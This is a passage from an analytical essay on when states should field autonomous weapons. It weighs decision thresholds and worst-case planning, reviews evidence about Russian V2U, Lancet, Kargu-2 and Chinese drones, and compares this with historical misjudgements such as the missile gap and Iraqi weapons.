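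Nobody knows the values of the four quantities, and the threshold is sensitive to them. If C + E is 25, the threshold is 0.5 when L is 25 but 0.1 when L is 225.

Still, a rough estimate can be enough. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, gives the example of a regulation that costs $100 million and has benefits somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion. Regulators should go ahead even if they can't say which figure in the range is most likely. Likewise, if analysts can say only that p is between 0.02 and 0.08, the government should not adopt, whichever threshold from 0.1 to 0.5 it uses. If they can say only that p is between 0.1 and 0.6, the calculation doesn't settle whether to adopt, and the government would do better to buy a hedge and more intelligence than to argue about the exact value of p.

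The formula also assumes that adopting in time prevents the whole delay loss. The Cato Institute's *Terrible Ifs* recommends that governments judge a precaution partly by how likely it is to work. If the government's drones have a 60% chance of working, adopting them prevents an expected loss of 45 rather than 75, and the threshold rises from 0.25 to 0.36.

The most serious simplification is to treat the neighbour's behaviour as independent of the government's. The neighbour makes its own calculation, and its p includes the chance that the government will panic. In 1985 the economists Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole showed how an advantage to the first mover can push both players to move earlier, because each fears that the other will pre-empt it. *A Reverse War of Attrition* (2026) models the contrary case, in which each player gains by waiting as long as the other also waits, but whoever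 moves last faces a penalty. This pushes both to move later, until the penalty becomes too large to risk. Weapons that could win a war in a day are more like the first case, while weapons that are expensive, provocative and only moderately useful are more like the second.

### Planning for the worst

A government that distrusts all these estimates could plan for the worst instead. In his *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech*, McNamara (1967) said that security depends on "assuming a worst plausible case, and having the ability to cope with it". Under maximin, a precise version of this idea from decision theory, the government ignores probabilities and picks the choice whose worst outcome is least bad.

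With the starting numbers, the worst outcome of waiting is a loss of 85, which is the delay loss plus the cost of adopting. The worst outcome of adopting seems to be a loss of only 25. So under maximin the government should adopt even if p is 0.01, whereas by the calculation it should wait until p reaches 0.25.

But E is an average. An E of 15 could mean a 20% chance of provoking an arms race that does 75 units of harm. The worst outcome of adopting would then cost 85, the same as the worst outcome of waiting, so maximin would not favour either choice. If the race would do 100 units of harm, because a malfunction on either side could start a war, maximin favours waiting. Worst-case planning seems to favour adoption only when the planner considers the worst case for waiting but not for adopting. Sunstein's *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) calls the strong form of that principle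 "literally paralyzing" because every choice, including doing nothing, carries some risk.

In 1962, according to Arms Control Wonk, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara advised President Kennedy to take the estimated requirement for nuclear forces, "double it and buy it". Five years later, he gave a speech in which he recommended planning for the worst but also blamed the arms race on each side's reactions to the other.

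According to the journalist Ron Suskind, US Vice President Dick Cheney went further in 2001, saying that if there was a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda to get a nuclear weapon, the United States had to respond as if it were certain. The calculation supports acting on a 1% chance only if L is at least 99 times C + E. That may be true when the threat is a nuclear bomb in a city and the response is an inquiry into a few scientists. For most AI weapons it would be a remarkable claim, and someone would have to argue for it. Stern and Wiener add that a policy that reduces the chance of missing a real threat generally raises the chance of acting on a false one.

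Sunstein discusses three conditions from the philosopher John Rawls that make the worst-case rule more reasonable: nobody can assign probabilities with any confidence, the chooser gives up little that he cares about by playing safe, and the alternatives could have outcomes he could hardly accept. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner adds that the disaster must be a credible threat. A small state that its neighbour might conquer can meet the third condition. But if it issues drones that attack without approval and the neighbour responds in kind, it has given up a good deal, so the second condition fails.

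Defences meet the second condition more easily. Suppose that interceptors cost 2, provoke nobody and would prevent 40 of the 75 units of loss from delay. The threshold for buying them is 2/42, or about 0.05. The government that puts p at 0.1 because its neighbour is "investigating" AI weapons should therefore buy the interceptors now, whether it relies on this calculation or plans for the worst.

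## What rivals are known to have fielded

To apply the formula to a real rival, a government has to estimate p from what outsiders have seen. Russia and Ukraine both use drones that can finish an attack on their own after an operator has picked the target. There is much less public evidence that any army has fielded drones that use AI to pick their own targets, and most of it concerns one Russian model, the V2U.

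Reports often use "AI drone" both for drones with an automatic final approach and for drones whose software chooses the targets. In an automatic final approach, an operator watching the camera picture marks a truck, and the software steers the drone into it even if jamming cuts the link. With machine choice of targets, the operator sends the drone towards an area and the software decides what to attack there. A drone that does this is plainly an autonomous weapon, while one with only an automatic final approach works more like a guided missile, because a person has already selected the target.

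### Finishing an attack that a person started

*How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, is the most detailed public study of these weapons in Russian service. It draws on Russian documents, more than 150 Russian Telegram channels and interviews with Ukrainian soldiers. One weapon it examines is the Lancet, which loiters in the air and then dives into its target. Usually a separate reconnaissance drone finds a target and sends video to a ground station, where the crew selects the target and passes its coordinates and picture to the Lancet. One Lancet operator said in an interview that he can switch on a feature called "Ira" for the end of the attack, and that it works even against fast armoured vehicles. The software therefore steers only at the end, after a person has chosen the target and switched the software on. The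 CSIS researchers think "Ira" is the same software that the manufacturer, ZALA Aero, sells for civilian drones that inspect energy installations and look for fires.

ZALA Aero has credited the Lancet with hitting fast Ukrainian sea drones, but Ukrainian specialists who studied the video told CSIS that the flight path looked like a human pilot's. In 2026, two US officials told the New York Times, in a report published by The Indian Express, that Russia was building Lancets that can circle and pick their own targets. If they are right, that version was still in development at the time.

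The best evidence that Russia has fielded the automatic final approach comes from a much cruder drone, the Molniya, which is made of foam and plywood. Volunteers designed it in garages, and the state then paid to mass-produce it. If the link fails after the operator has locked on to a target, the software follows that moving shape. It doesn't classify what it is following, so it can't distinguish a tank from a tractor. According to CSIS, this feature is standard on every mass-produced version. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s in September 2025, compared with about 400 Lancets. The first Molniyas cost around $300 each, and a Lancet costs around $50,000.

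Ukraine has fielded the same ability. On 1 June 2025, in Operation Spiderweb, 117 Ukrainian drones attacked bomber bases deep inside Russia. According to *The Machines Aren't Waiting* (2025), by the Canadian peace research group Project Ploughshares, people chose the targets, and a drone that had locked on could keep tracking and strike by itself if it lost contact. It is unclear how many of the drones had to do this. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's deputy prime minister, told The Guardian that "we strive for full autonomy", but this is a goal and doesn't show that Ukraine has fully autonomous drones.

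*The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, from the Institute for the Study of War, concludes that Russian and Ukrainian AI drones still need an operator for tasks such as identifying a target. CSIS researchers would agree about most Russian drones but think the V2U is an exception.

### What a teardown can show

When Ukrainian forces bring down a drone without destroying it, Ukraine's military intelligence agency, HUR, may take it apart and publish what it finds. Much of what outsiders know about Russian AI weapons comes from these teardowns.

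HUR published its teardown of the V2U, a winged attack drone that carries up to about 3 kilograms of explosive for 40 to 60 kilometres, in June 2025. Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone* lists a Chinese minicomputer with an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a processor that can run image-recognition software on board. HUR also found a single satellite navigation module and a modem with a SIM card from a Ukrainian mobile operator. The drone probably also navigates by comparing its camera picture with stored photographs of the ground.

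The processor shows that the drone could recognize targets, but doesn't prove that it does. As Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* points out, many companies use Jetson boards, including Skydio and Helsing, and the V2U could use its board just to match images of the ground. The camera shows how much detail the software could get. The modem shows that somebody could have watched and approved the attack, but a teardown can't show whether anybody did.

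The stored software can reveal the most. Investigators who manage to read it can learn which kinds of object it recognizes, and whether recognizing one starts an attack or only draws a box on the operator's screen. The V2U reportedly runs a trained version of YOLOv5, a free program that finds objects in pictures. But the software may not survive the crash, and later drones may carry a different version. *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, warns that even examining a weapon's insides won't always make clear what it can do.

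The V2U drones that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 had modems. According to CSIS, those it intercepted in October and November had no modem or other means of outside communication, so nobody could have approved their strikes after launch. Either the crews had given them a fixed place or a particular object to hit, as with a cruise missile, or the drones chose targets when they arrived. Their recognition software makes the second explanation more likely, since a drone that only flies to set coordinates doesn't need it. But the software isn't conclusive evidence, because it might only correct the drone's aim at a target the crew had already chosen.

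HUR is also a party to the war, and Ukraine wants its allies to stop Russia from getting these components. CSIS examined 705 AI-related parts from Russian drones and found that American companies made 57% of the processors. Faking circuit boards on that scale would be hard, but a government should be more careful with Ukrainian statements about what the boards do.

### Does the V2U pick its own targets?

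Reports of the first teardown of Russia's V2U strike drone already differed on whether it selects its own targets. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine's intel reveals inside look at Russia’s new V2U strike drone* (2025) describes autonomous target selection as the drone's special feature. SMG Conferences' *AI-Enabled Russian Loitering Munition Built on NVIDIA, Sony, Intel Components* quotes the more cautious wording of the Ukrainian analysis itself, "automatic targeting possible".

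These two articles, like those in Militarnyi and Calibre Defence, rest on HUR's findings, so the four count as one piece of evidence. Suppose a government thinks there is an even chance that the V2U picks its own targets, and that HUR's findings are twice as likely if it does than if it doesn't. Its estimate should rise from 0.5 to 0.67. If it counted each article as a separate discovery, its estimate would rise to 0.94.

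CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely fielded" a fully autonomous drone in combat, based on the missing modems, the computer and software, and the behaviour of V2Us in the air. The behaviour is the weakest evidence. In May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route when they came across a group of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked. CSIS takes this to mean that the drones chose the targets together. But V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in the following two months still had modems, so an operator might have seen the vehicles and ordered the attack. The same behaviour from drones without modems would be much stronger evidence. CSIS also suggests that V2Us recognize one another by markings on their wings and so can fly as a group without radio, but says it can't confirm this.

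Software seems to have picked the target in the July 2026 strike on the Zaporizhzhia petrol station, which fits CSIS's conclusion. That is still an inference from wreckage, but the evidence comes a year after the first teardown and suggests that Russia did not abandon the idea.

Russia has probably fielded drones that choose their own targets, though nobody outside Russia has published a reliable count. One of them, the V2U, seems to have been in use since February 2025. Russian engineers have since made electric and petrol versions, as well as a reconnaissance version that lands by parachute, which suggests that the V2U is in regular service rather than still being tested as a prototype.

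The evidence on Russia's larger Shahed drones is weaker. According to UNITED24 Media's *Russia Deploys Upgraded Shahed Drones With Nvidia AI and Western Tech*, HUR found a Jetson computer in one and believes that it makes target recognition possible. A Ukrainian officer makes a much stronger claim in Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*, saying that the new Shahed finds targets and selects the most valuable. The Jetson is consistent with his claim, but also with a drone that uses the computer only to navigate.

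Russian companies have also claimed abilities that never appeared at the front. In 2021 the drone maker Kronshtadt presented Grom, an armed drone meant to direct a swarm of up to ten smaller drones that would divide up tasks. Three years later the company was still showing airframes. Ukrainian specialists took apart Orion, a Kronshtadt drone used in the war, and found no advanced computer on board. By August 2025 people in the industry thought the company was heading for bankruptcy.

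CSIS found no sign that Russia has used Kronshtadt's drone swarms, which is strong evidence that they don't work. Russia readily sends unfinished weapons into combat, and Ukrainian specialists have been examining its drones for years, so if the swarms worked, Russia would probably have used them and someone would have noticed. A similar lack of evidence shows much less about a country at peace, because nobody else gets to examine its drones.

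### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known claim that drones chose their own human targets comes from Libya's civil war. In spring 2020, the Government of National Accord's forces, with Turkish help, pushed Khalifa Haftar's troops back from Tripoli. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) wrote that armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down Haftar's convoys and retreating soldiers. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives at its target and explodes. The panel added that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator.

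The panel's "or" means that ordinary armed drones could have made all the attacks. Its sentence about programming describes what the weapons could do without a data link, and the panel doesn't identify any attack that a Kargu-2 made without one. For this part of its report, the panel cites confidential military contacts, the UN mission in Libya, published papers, its own analysis and social media commentary, but it doesn't explain how any of these established what mode the drones were in.

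The panel was investigating breaches of an arms embargo. To show that Turkey had broken it, the panel only needed to establish that Turkish weapons were in Libya, not whether an operator or the software had chosen the targets.

Journalists then made the claim firmer. A Verge article, reproduced in Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, warned that the panel had not said outright that autonomous drones killed people without supervision. But it misread the "significant casualties" in the panel's next paragraph as Haftar's soldiers, when the sentence is about his air-defence systems. In December 2021, the Fortune journalist Jeremy Kahn (2021) wrote in *The world just blew a 'historic opportunity' to stop killer robots* that, according to the UN, a Kargu-2 had "likely" tracked and targeted fleeing fighters in one engagement. The panel's paragraph doesn't give a likelihood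 or describe a particular engagement.

Özgür Güleryüz, chief executive of the manufacturer, STM, denied it. He said that an operator has to press a button and can cancel the attack, according to The EurAsian Times (2021). He also said that the drone used autonomy only to navigate and to tell people, animals and vehicles apart. İsmail Demir, a senior Turkish defence official, denied it too, but he conceded in TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* that Turkey had the technology to field such a weapon. Both men had reasons to deny the story, but STM also had reasons to exaggerate in its advertising, which said the drone could use machine learning against vehicles and people. UNIDIR suggests that contractors' boasts about AI are often no more credible than such denials.

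Zachary Kallenborn, a specialist on drone warfare, concluded in George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren't science fiction* (2021) that the Kargu-2 drone can attack people autonomously, but that outsiders can't tell whether it did so in Libya. He told The Verge that the drone looks the same whether a person or its software is flying it, so witnesses couldn't settle the question. The deaths and injuries aren't conclusive either, because rockets and howitzers were fired in the same battle. Settling it would require a flight record, the software from a recovered drone or testimony from the crew, and none of these has become public.

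The answer also depends on what counts as choosing a target. UNIDIR notes that if the drones only locked on to targets and followed them with their cameras, they were closer to heat-seeking missiles. It guesses that they had some ability to pick out moving objects, and perhaps to tell people from cars.

Hitoshi Nasu, a professor of international law, argues in the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) that the law is concerned with whether commanders limited the drones to places where they could attack lawfully, and that the debate over whether a robot has killed anyone misses this point. He is right about the law. A neighbour of Turkey considering the deployment condition needs to know whether Turkish units now have drones that can choose targets, and a single death in 2020 wouldn't settle that.

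The best evidence on that comes from STM, which now advertises a capability it used to deny. According to STM (2026), its head, Güleryüz, announced that a swarm of 20 Kargus had achieved "the fully autonomous destruction of targets" with live ammunition at EFES-2026, a large Turkish exercise, after trials in Ankara in January. He called it a world first. This was a test or display, and the only witness quoted is Güleryüz, whose company sells the drones. It's also unclear whether the swarm found its targets or only divided up targets that somebody had chosen beforehand.

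### China's drones, for sale and on parade

In November 2019 the US defence secretary, Mark Esper, told an NSCAI conference that "Chinese weapons manufacturers are selling drones advertised as capable of full autonomy", including lethal strikes, according to the official text published by the US Department of Defense. Breaking Defense (2019) noted that he stressed "advertised", but other reports dropped the word. Defense One's *SecDef* (2019) presents the speech as an official acknowledgement that China is selling drones that can kill with little or no human oversight. It also places the buyers in the Middle East, although Esper mentioned the Middle East only in a separate sentence about the Chinese government's exports of advanced military drones.

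FlightGlobal's *DoD warns China exporting killer autonomous drones* could not establish which drone Esper meant, though journalists pointed to the Blowfish, a small armed helicopter drone made by the Chinese company Ziyan. Two years later Kahn wrote, without giving a source, that China had sold drones with autonomous attack capabilities to Pakistan. The evidence for the original claim is a sales pitch, which counts as a statement in the six stages. Even if the pitch was honest, it would show only what a company offered to foreigners, not what the Chinese army had.

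China has also displayed drones. At a 2016 air show in Zhuhai, a Chinese supplier flew 67 drones together, but their attack on a missile launcher appeared only in a separate animated film. The Beijing parade of September 2025 included several models of drone meant to fly into battle alongside fighter jets. The parade is evidence that China has built these aircraft, or at least realistic mock-ups, but not that they can keep up with a jet in combat. Even a drone that can keep up might leave every decision to fire to the pilot.

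Three US officials told the New York Times that the Pentagon had concluded from the display that the American programme was behind. They may also have had secret evidence. But the same article, again citing US officials, describes China's work on letting AI make battlefield decisions as "experimenting". It also says that China is developing systems that would let dozens of drones coordinate attacks without human input. Both descriptions refer to research or testing. Project Ploughshares lists several other Chinese projects, including tests of swarms, a drone designed to carry 100 smaller ones, and a mock urban battle with drones and "robot wolves". None of these projects shows that a combat unit has received a drone that picks its own targets.

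Procurement notices could provide further evidence. Chinese military bodies publish some of their tenders and contract awards, and researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have studied them to learn what AI the armed forces want. A tender for swarm software shows that somebody in the army wants it and probably doesn't have enough of it yet. A contract award is better evidence, but it doesn't show that the software has been fielded. Because China doesn't have to publish its secret purchases, an analyst who counts notices will tend to find many for translation, logistics and image-analysis software and few for the weapons that would matter most in a surprise attack. The notices are therefore more useful for judging China's decision-support systems than its autonomous weapons.

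The Pentagon's annual reports to Congress on the Chinese military have a different weakness. Their writers can draw on secret intelligence, but outsiders see the conclusions without most of the evidence. The Pentagon also wants money to compete with China, and it asked for more than $13 billion for autonomous systems in its latest budget. A reader applying the deployment condition should look for a named system and the unit that has it. A claim that China is "developing", "pursuing" or "advancing" AI weapons describes research.

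### The claims by stage

| Claim | Who made it | Evidence | Independently confirmed? | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian Lancets and Molniyas can finish an attack after an operator picks the target | CSIS, a Lancet operator | Interviews, Russian channels, launch figures | Yes | Use in combat |
| Ukrainian drones can do the same | Project Ploughshares, Ukrainian officials | Accounts of Operation Spiderweb and of other attacks | Yes | Use in combat |
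| Russia's V2U picks its own targets | Ukrainian intelligence, CSIS | Teardowns, missing modems, behaviour in the air | Partly, since most of the evidence comes from Ukraine | Probably use in combat |
| New Lancets pick their own targets | Two unnamed US officials | Not public | No | Research or test |
| New Shaheds pick their own targets | A Ukrainian officer | A processor that could run the software | No | The drone is in combat, but its choice of targets is unproven |
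| Kronshtadt's drones fight as a swarm | The company | Presentations | No, and the evidence is against it | Display |
| Kargu-2s in Libya could attack without a link to an operator | UN Panel of Experts on Libya | Confidential and published sources | No, and the maker denies that they attacked autonomously | The drone was in combat, but autonomous attack is unproven |
| Twenty Kargus destroyed targets autonomously in 2026 | STM | An exercise | No | Test or display |
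| Chinese firms sell fully autonomous drones | Mark Esper | Advertising | No | Statement |
| Chinese drones can fly into battle alongside fighter jets | China's armed forces | A parade | Only that the aircraft exist | Display |
| Groups of Chinese drones can coordinate attacks without humans | Two unnamed US officials, who say China is developing this | Not public | No | Research or test |

### Where the deployment condition is met

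Russia has used drones with an automatic final approach since about 2024 and launches thousands of them a month, so a neighbouring government that follows the deployment condition has enough evidence to field its own. It would probably have been free to do so anyway, because these drones are useful against jamming regardless of what Russia has.

Drones that pick their own targets are a closer case. Suppose Estonia reads CSIS's "likely" as a probability of about 0.7. That is above the thresholds of 0.25 and 0.5 in the worked example, with and without a hedge, but below the 0.85 that a very strict government might want. Estonia has a belligerent neighbour and little room to retreat, so its delay loss is large and it can reasonably treat the V2U as good evidence. This would justify fielding a similar small drone with a range of tens of kilometres. It wouldn't justify fielding an autonomous submarine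 or a swarm of a thousand drones, since nobody has shown that Russia has either.

Public evidence doesn't show that China has fielded any autonomous weapon of the kind the arms-race debate is about. The strongest evidence is a parade and remarks by unnamed officials, who speak of experiments. Taiwan may still have good reasons to buy autonomous drones, such as sinking landing ships, but it can't cite Chinese fielding as one of them. If the American government has secret evidence that Chinese units have these weapons, it could tell members of Congress which system and which unit without explaining how it knows.

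The condition is hardest to apply to decision-support systems. Software at a headquarters leaves no wreckage, and outsiders may learn of it only when its owner talks about it, as the Americans have about Maven in the war with Iran. China's tenders suggest demand for such software, but not whether commanders use it. This lack of evidence matters less than it would for weapons, because a government can usually judge the software by whether it helps its own officers.

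Greece, which has long-standing disputes with Turkey, would have to judge whether Turkey has fielded an autonomous Kargu, since a software update may be all Turkey needs to make its existing drones autonomous. A company announcement isn't enough evidence. Greece could treat the weapon as fielded if its intelligence services confirmed that the 20 drones at EFES-2026 found their own targets and that Turkish units have many more like them.

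Russian and Chinese planners can apply the condition too. Russia can show that Ukraine has fielded drones with an automatic final approach, although Ukraine did so while defending itself against a Russian invasion. China has less evidence of American fielding than American speeches suggest. The Pentagon launched its Replicator programme in 2023 to field thousands of uncrewed systems by August 2025, but according to Project Ploughshares, reports suggest it had received hundreds by then. A Chinese analyst who treated the announcement as evidence of fielding would have overestimated the American fleet several times over.

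## How well states have judged rivals' weapons programmes before

Outsiders can't yet check most claims about Russian or Chinese AI weapons. But governments made similar claims about older weapons, and in several famous cases evidence from soldiers, satellites, inspectors or defectors later showed what the rival had. The governments had badly overestimated some programmes and badly underestimated others.

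### Weapons that weren't there

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. He had good reason to worry, because German chemists had discovered nuclear fission eight months earlier, Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized, and some of the world's best physicists still worked in Germany. The United States later spent about $2 billion to build a bomb first.

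By early 1942 the German army had decided that a bomb would take too long to affect the war, and from then on the Germans did little more than small experiments towards a reactor. The Americans got good evidence of this in November 1944, when the Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists who followed the Allied armies across Europe, found the papers of the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker in Strasbourg. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's chief scientist, concluded from them that Germany had no bomb and couldn't make one soon. The most advanced German reactor, which the team reached in a cave at Haigerloch in April 1945, had never sustained a chain reaction.

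Some people in Britain had suspected from public information that Germany had no large atomic bomb programme. The refugee physicist Rudolf Peierls checked the lecture lists of German universities and saw that most of the physicists were teaching in their usual places, which was unlikely if Germany had a huge secret project. By early 1944 British intelligence also thought that no such programme existed.

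The fear of a German bomb was mistaken, but it may still have been right to act on it. Delay risked a Nazi monopoly on atomic bombs, which would have been a catastrophe, so even a small probability of a German bomb was enough to justify acting. By the end of 1944 that probability had fallen to almost nothing, but the United States carried on, partly because it was still fighting Japan. Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos because Germany had given up.

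The next scare began in October 1957, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. The following August, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had the technical and industrial capacity to field 100 of these intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) in 1960, and perhaps 500 by 1962. The journalist I. F. Stone recalled in The New York Review of Books in 1968 that Air Force officials had leaked figures of 400 to 500 to the press, while Britain's Institute for Strategic Studies counted only 35. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign.

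American satellites began photographing the Soviet Union in August 1960. According to The American Prospect (1994), the intelligence agencies estimated in 1961 that the Soviet Union had only four ICBMs in place, all on low alert at the Plesetsk test site. The declassified estimate from September 1961 gives a range of 10 to 25 launchers, but even 25 is only a twentieth of 500.

The Soviet Union had the capacity to build more, but its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, decided that his first ICBM was too expensive, cumbersome and vulnerable to mass-produce, and chose to wait for a better one. Wohlstetter (1974), in *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?*, notes that Khrushchev also did what he could to make the world believe he had more ICBMs than he did. Wohlstetter adds that the Americans underestimated the shorter-range missiles aimed at Europe by about as much as they overestimated the ICBMs. Their estimate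 of the total was therefore roughly right, but they were wrong about which continent most of the missiles threatened.

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies estimated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, including 100 to 500 tonnes of chemical agents, and that it had restarted its nuclear programme. UN inspectors then carried out about 700 inspections and found no stockpiles. The United States and its allies invaded anyway in March 2003 and sent the Iraq Survey Group, more than a thousand people, to find the weapons. In 2004 the group's head, Charles Duelfer, reported that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear programme in 1991, and had given up its biological weapons programme by 1996. His teams found only some old, abandoned chemical shells. Duelfer also thought that Saddam Hussein had wanted to restart these programmes once sanctions ended,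 so the Americans had judged his intentions more accurately than his weapons.

### Weapons that governments missed

The same agencies had made the opposite mistake about Iraq twelve years earlier. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq started a secret programme to enrich uranium for a bomb. International inspectors visited the nuclear sites Iraq had declared and found nothing wrong. The Americans had two nuclear sites on their target list when they began bombing Iraq in January 1991, and inspectors found more than twenty after the war.

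The Americans missed so much partly because Iraq was enriching uranium with an old method. It used calutrons, machines with enormous magnets that the Americans had used in the 1940s and then abandoned as inefficient. Analysts weren't looking for calutrons because they saw no reason anyone would still want them.

The Soviet biological weapons programme was a much larger secret. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, and a 1972 treaty banned them worldwide. The Soviet Union signed the treaty but expanded its own programme. In the following years it set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation making medicines and vaccines, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

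In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected a leak, but Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that explanation plausible. Western governments learned how big the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

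The United States failed to see a large Soviet programme, while Soviet officials believed in an American one that didn't exist. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy director, who moved to the United States in 1992, said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were also cheating.

### What McNamara and Wohlstetter counted

Discussing the missile gap in a September 1967 speech, Robert McNamara said the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans. Stone's review quotes him as saying that in 1961 the Soviet Union had very few operational ICBMs but could have built many more. The United States built many more missiles of its own in case that happened. By 1967 it had 1,000 Minuteman missile launchers, 656 launchers on submarines and about 600 long-range bombers. McNamara estimated that 400 of the 2,200 weapons on alert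 would destroy a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry.

Wohlstetter thought this story had become a myth. He collected all the long-term forecasts of Soviet missile and bomber numbers from the defence secretaries' annual statements between 1962 and 1971, and compared them with what the Soviet Union had deployed by mid-1972. Each of the 51 forecasts gave a range, and the middle of that range was too high only twice.

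| Soviet weapon | Forecasts | Forecasts whose top figure was too high | Average middle forecast, as a share of the actual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | 11 | 2 | 67% |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 15 | 3 | 74% |
| Heavy bombers | 14 | 2 | 91% |
| Medium bombers | 11 | 2 | 77% |

American forecasts of Soviet missile numbers were at their worst in the mid-1960s. In April 1965 McNamara saw no sign that the Soviet Union wanted a nuclear force as large as America's. *Russia Rushes ICBMs, U.S. Studies Own Pace*, a newspaper report from his time in office, said American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to need several years to match the number of ICBMs the United States already had. In *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, McNamara raised the forecast for fiscal year 1968 from 514–582 launchers to 600–700. The Soviet Union had 720 by October 1967,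 a few months into that fiscal year, and it later overtook the United States.

McNamara and Wohlstetter can both be right. McNamara was explaining a decision made in 1961, just after the missile gap, and compared the American arsenal with what the United States needed. Wohlstetter compared American forecasts, starting in February 1962, with Soviet launchers and bombers. A government can forecast too few enemy missiles and still build too many of its own if it adds a large enough safety margin. McNamara did roughly this when he advised Kennedy to double the estimated requirement.

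Stone also didn't believe that poor information explained the buildup. He pointed out that McNamara read the secret reports when he took office in 1961 and told reporters that there was no missile gap. The next day, Kennedy's press secretary called this "absolutely wrong", and six weeks later Kennedy launched a huge missile programme. Stone thought the administration built more missiles than it believed it needed in order to placate the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the aviation industry, who were angry that McNamara opposed a new bomber, the B-70. His evidence for this motive is thin, since part of it comes from Arthur Schlesinger, a historian and Kennedy aide who was guessing at McNamara's reasons. But McNamara clearly knew early on that the gap was false, and the buildup went ahead anyway, so better intelligence can only restrain a government that is willing to act on it.

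Wohlstetter's figures are also limited because he counted launchers and bombers but not warheads, and his "actual" numbers were American estimates made after the deployments, not Soviet records. The 51 forecasts aren't independent either. Many of them missed the same event, the Soviet Union's decision to expand its missile forces in the mid-1960s, so they are more like a few mistakes repeated each year.

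Wohlstetter notes in passing that American forecasts of how many launchers the Soviet Union would finish were accurate when construction had already started, on average 3% too low for ICBMs and 2% too high for submarine missiles. The forecasts were much too low for launchers not yet started. Excluding those already under construction, the Soviet Union added about three times as many ICBMs as the middle forecast and twice as many submarine missiles. So the Americans could judge accurately what a rival was building but not what it would decide to build next.

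This supports the deployment condition, but it also gives advocates of going first an argument, because the American forecasts were too low. A government that had waited because it trusted those forecasts would have been surprised year after year.

### Why the estimates went wrong

The belief in a missile gap arose when American analysts estimated how many ICBMs Soviet factories could make, and officials and journalists reported that figure as the number the Soviet Union would have. Einstein's warning about a German atomic bomb also rested on capacity, since Germany had the physicists and the uranium. Capacity is easier to estimate than intentions because factories and scientists are easier to observe than decisions, but a state can usually build many more kinds of weapon than it does.

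Analysts also assumed that rivals think as they do. Many American strategists believed that about 200 missiles were enough to deter an attack, because they could destroy a country's main cities. Around 1965 the Soviet Union had about 200 ICBMs, and the strategists expected it to stop there. But Soviet leaders may not have based the size of their force on a military requirement. John Hines and two colleagues concluded in a 1995 study for the Pentagon that the Soviet arms industry's need for steady production largely determined how many missiles it built. Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne cite this study in *The "Action-Reaction" Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities* (2021) to argue against the idea that Soviet buildups were reactions to American ones.

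The people making the estimates often had something to gain. The Air Force, which would operate most of the new American missiles, gave the highest estimates of the Soviet ICBM force. According to WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, McNamara thought that the Air Force had misread scant data without meaning to mislead anyone. People can easily settle on the reading that suits their employer when the data are scant.

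Sources have interests as well. "Curveball", an Iraqi engineer who wanted asylum in Germany, described mobile biological weapons factories. American agencies relied on him without questioning him properly, and in 2011 he admitted making up the story. Interests can also push estimates down. In the 1980s Western governments valued Iraq as a counterweight to Iran, and Western companies sold it machinery that it used in its weapons programmes, so few people had much reason to look for a secret bomb project.

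Rivals can deceive outsiders by hiding weapons or by exaggerating them. The Soviet Union hid its biological weapons and exaggerated its ICBM force. Saddam Hussein did some of both. He destroyed his stockpiles without keeping convincing records, and according to Duelfer he wanted Iran to think he might still have them. No inspectors were in Iraq from December 1998 until November 2002, so American analysts assumed that its weapons work had continued as before in those years.

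Even things that analysts could see were often ambiguous. In the 1960s the Soviet Union began building a defensive system that the Americans called "Tallinn". McNamara told Johnson in a memorandum that its interceptors might be meant to shoot down missiles or only aircraft. According to the US State Department's Office of the Historian, the Joint Chiefs cited Tallinn as a reason to build American missile defences, and officials later judged the system weak. In 2002 the Americans had a similar argument over aluminium tubes that Iraq was buying. Most agencies thought the tubes were for enriching uranium, but experts at the Department of Energy correctly thought they were for artillery rockets.

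A count of units can mislead too. McNamara recalled in the same interview that in the early 1950s NATO believed the Soviet Union could field 175 divisions and that the alliance needed 92 to stop them. In the 1960s, Pentagon analysts found that many of the Soviet divisions had only a fraction of their soldiers and equipment. A rival's new drone brigade could also be short of soldiers and equipment.

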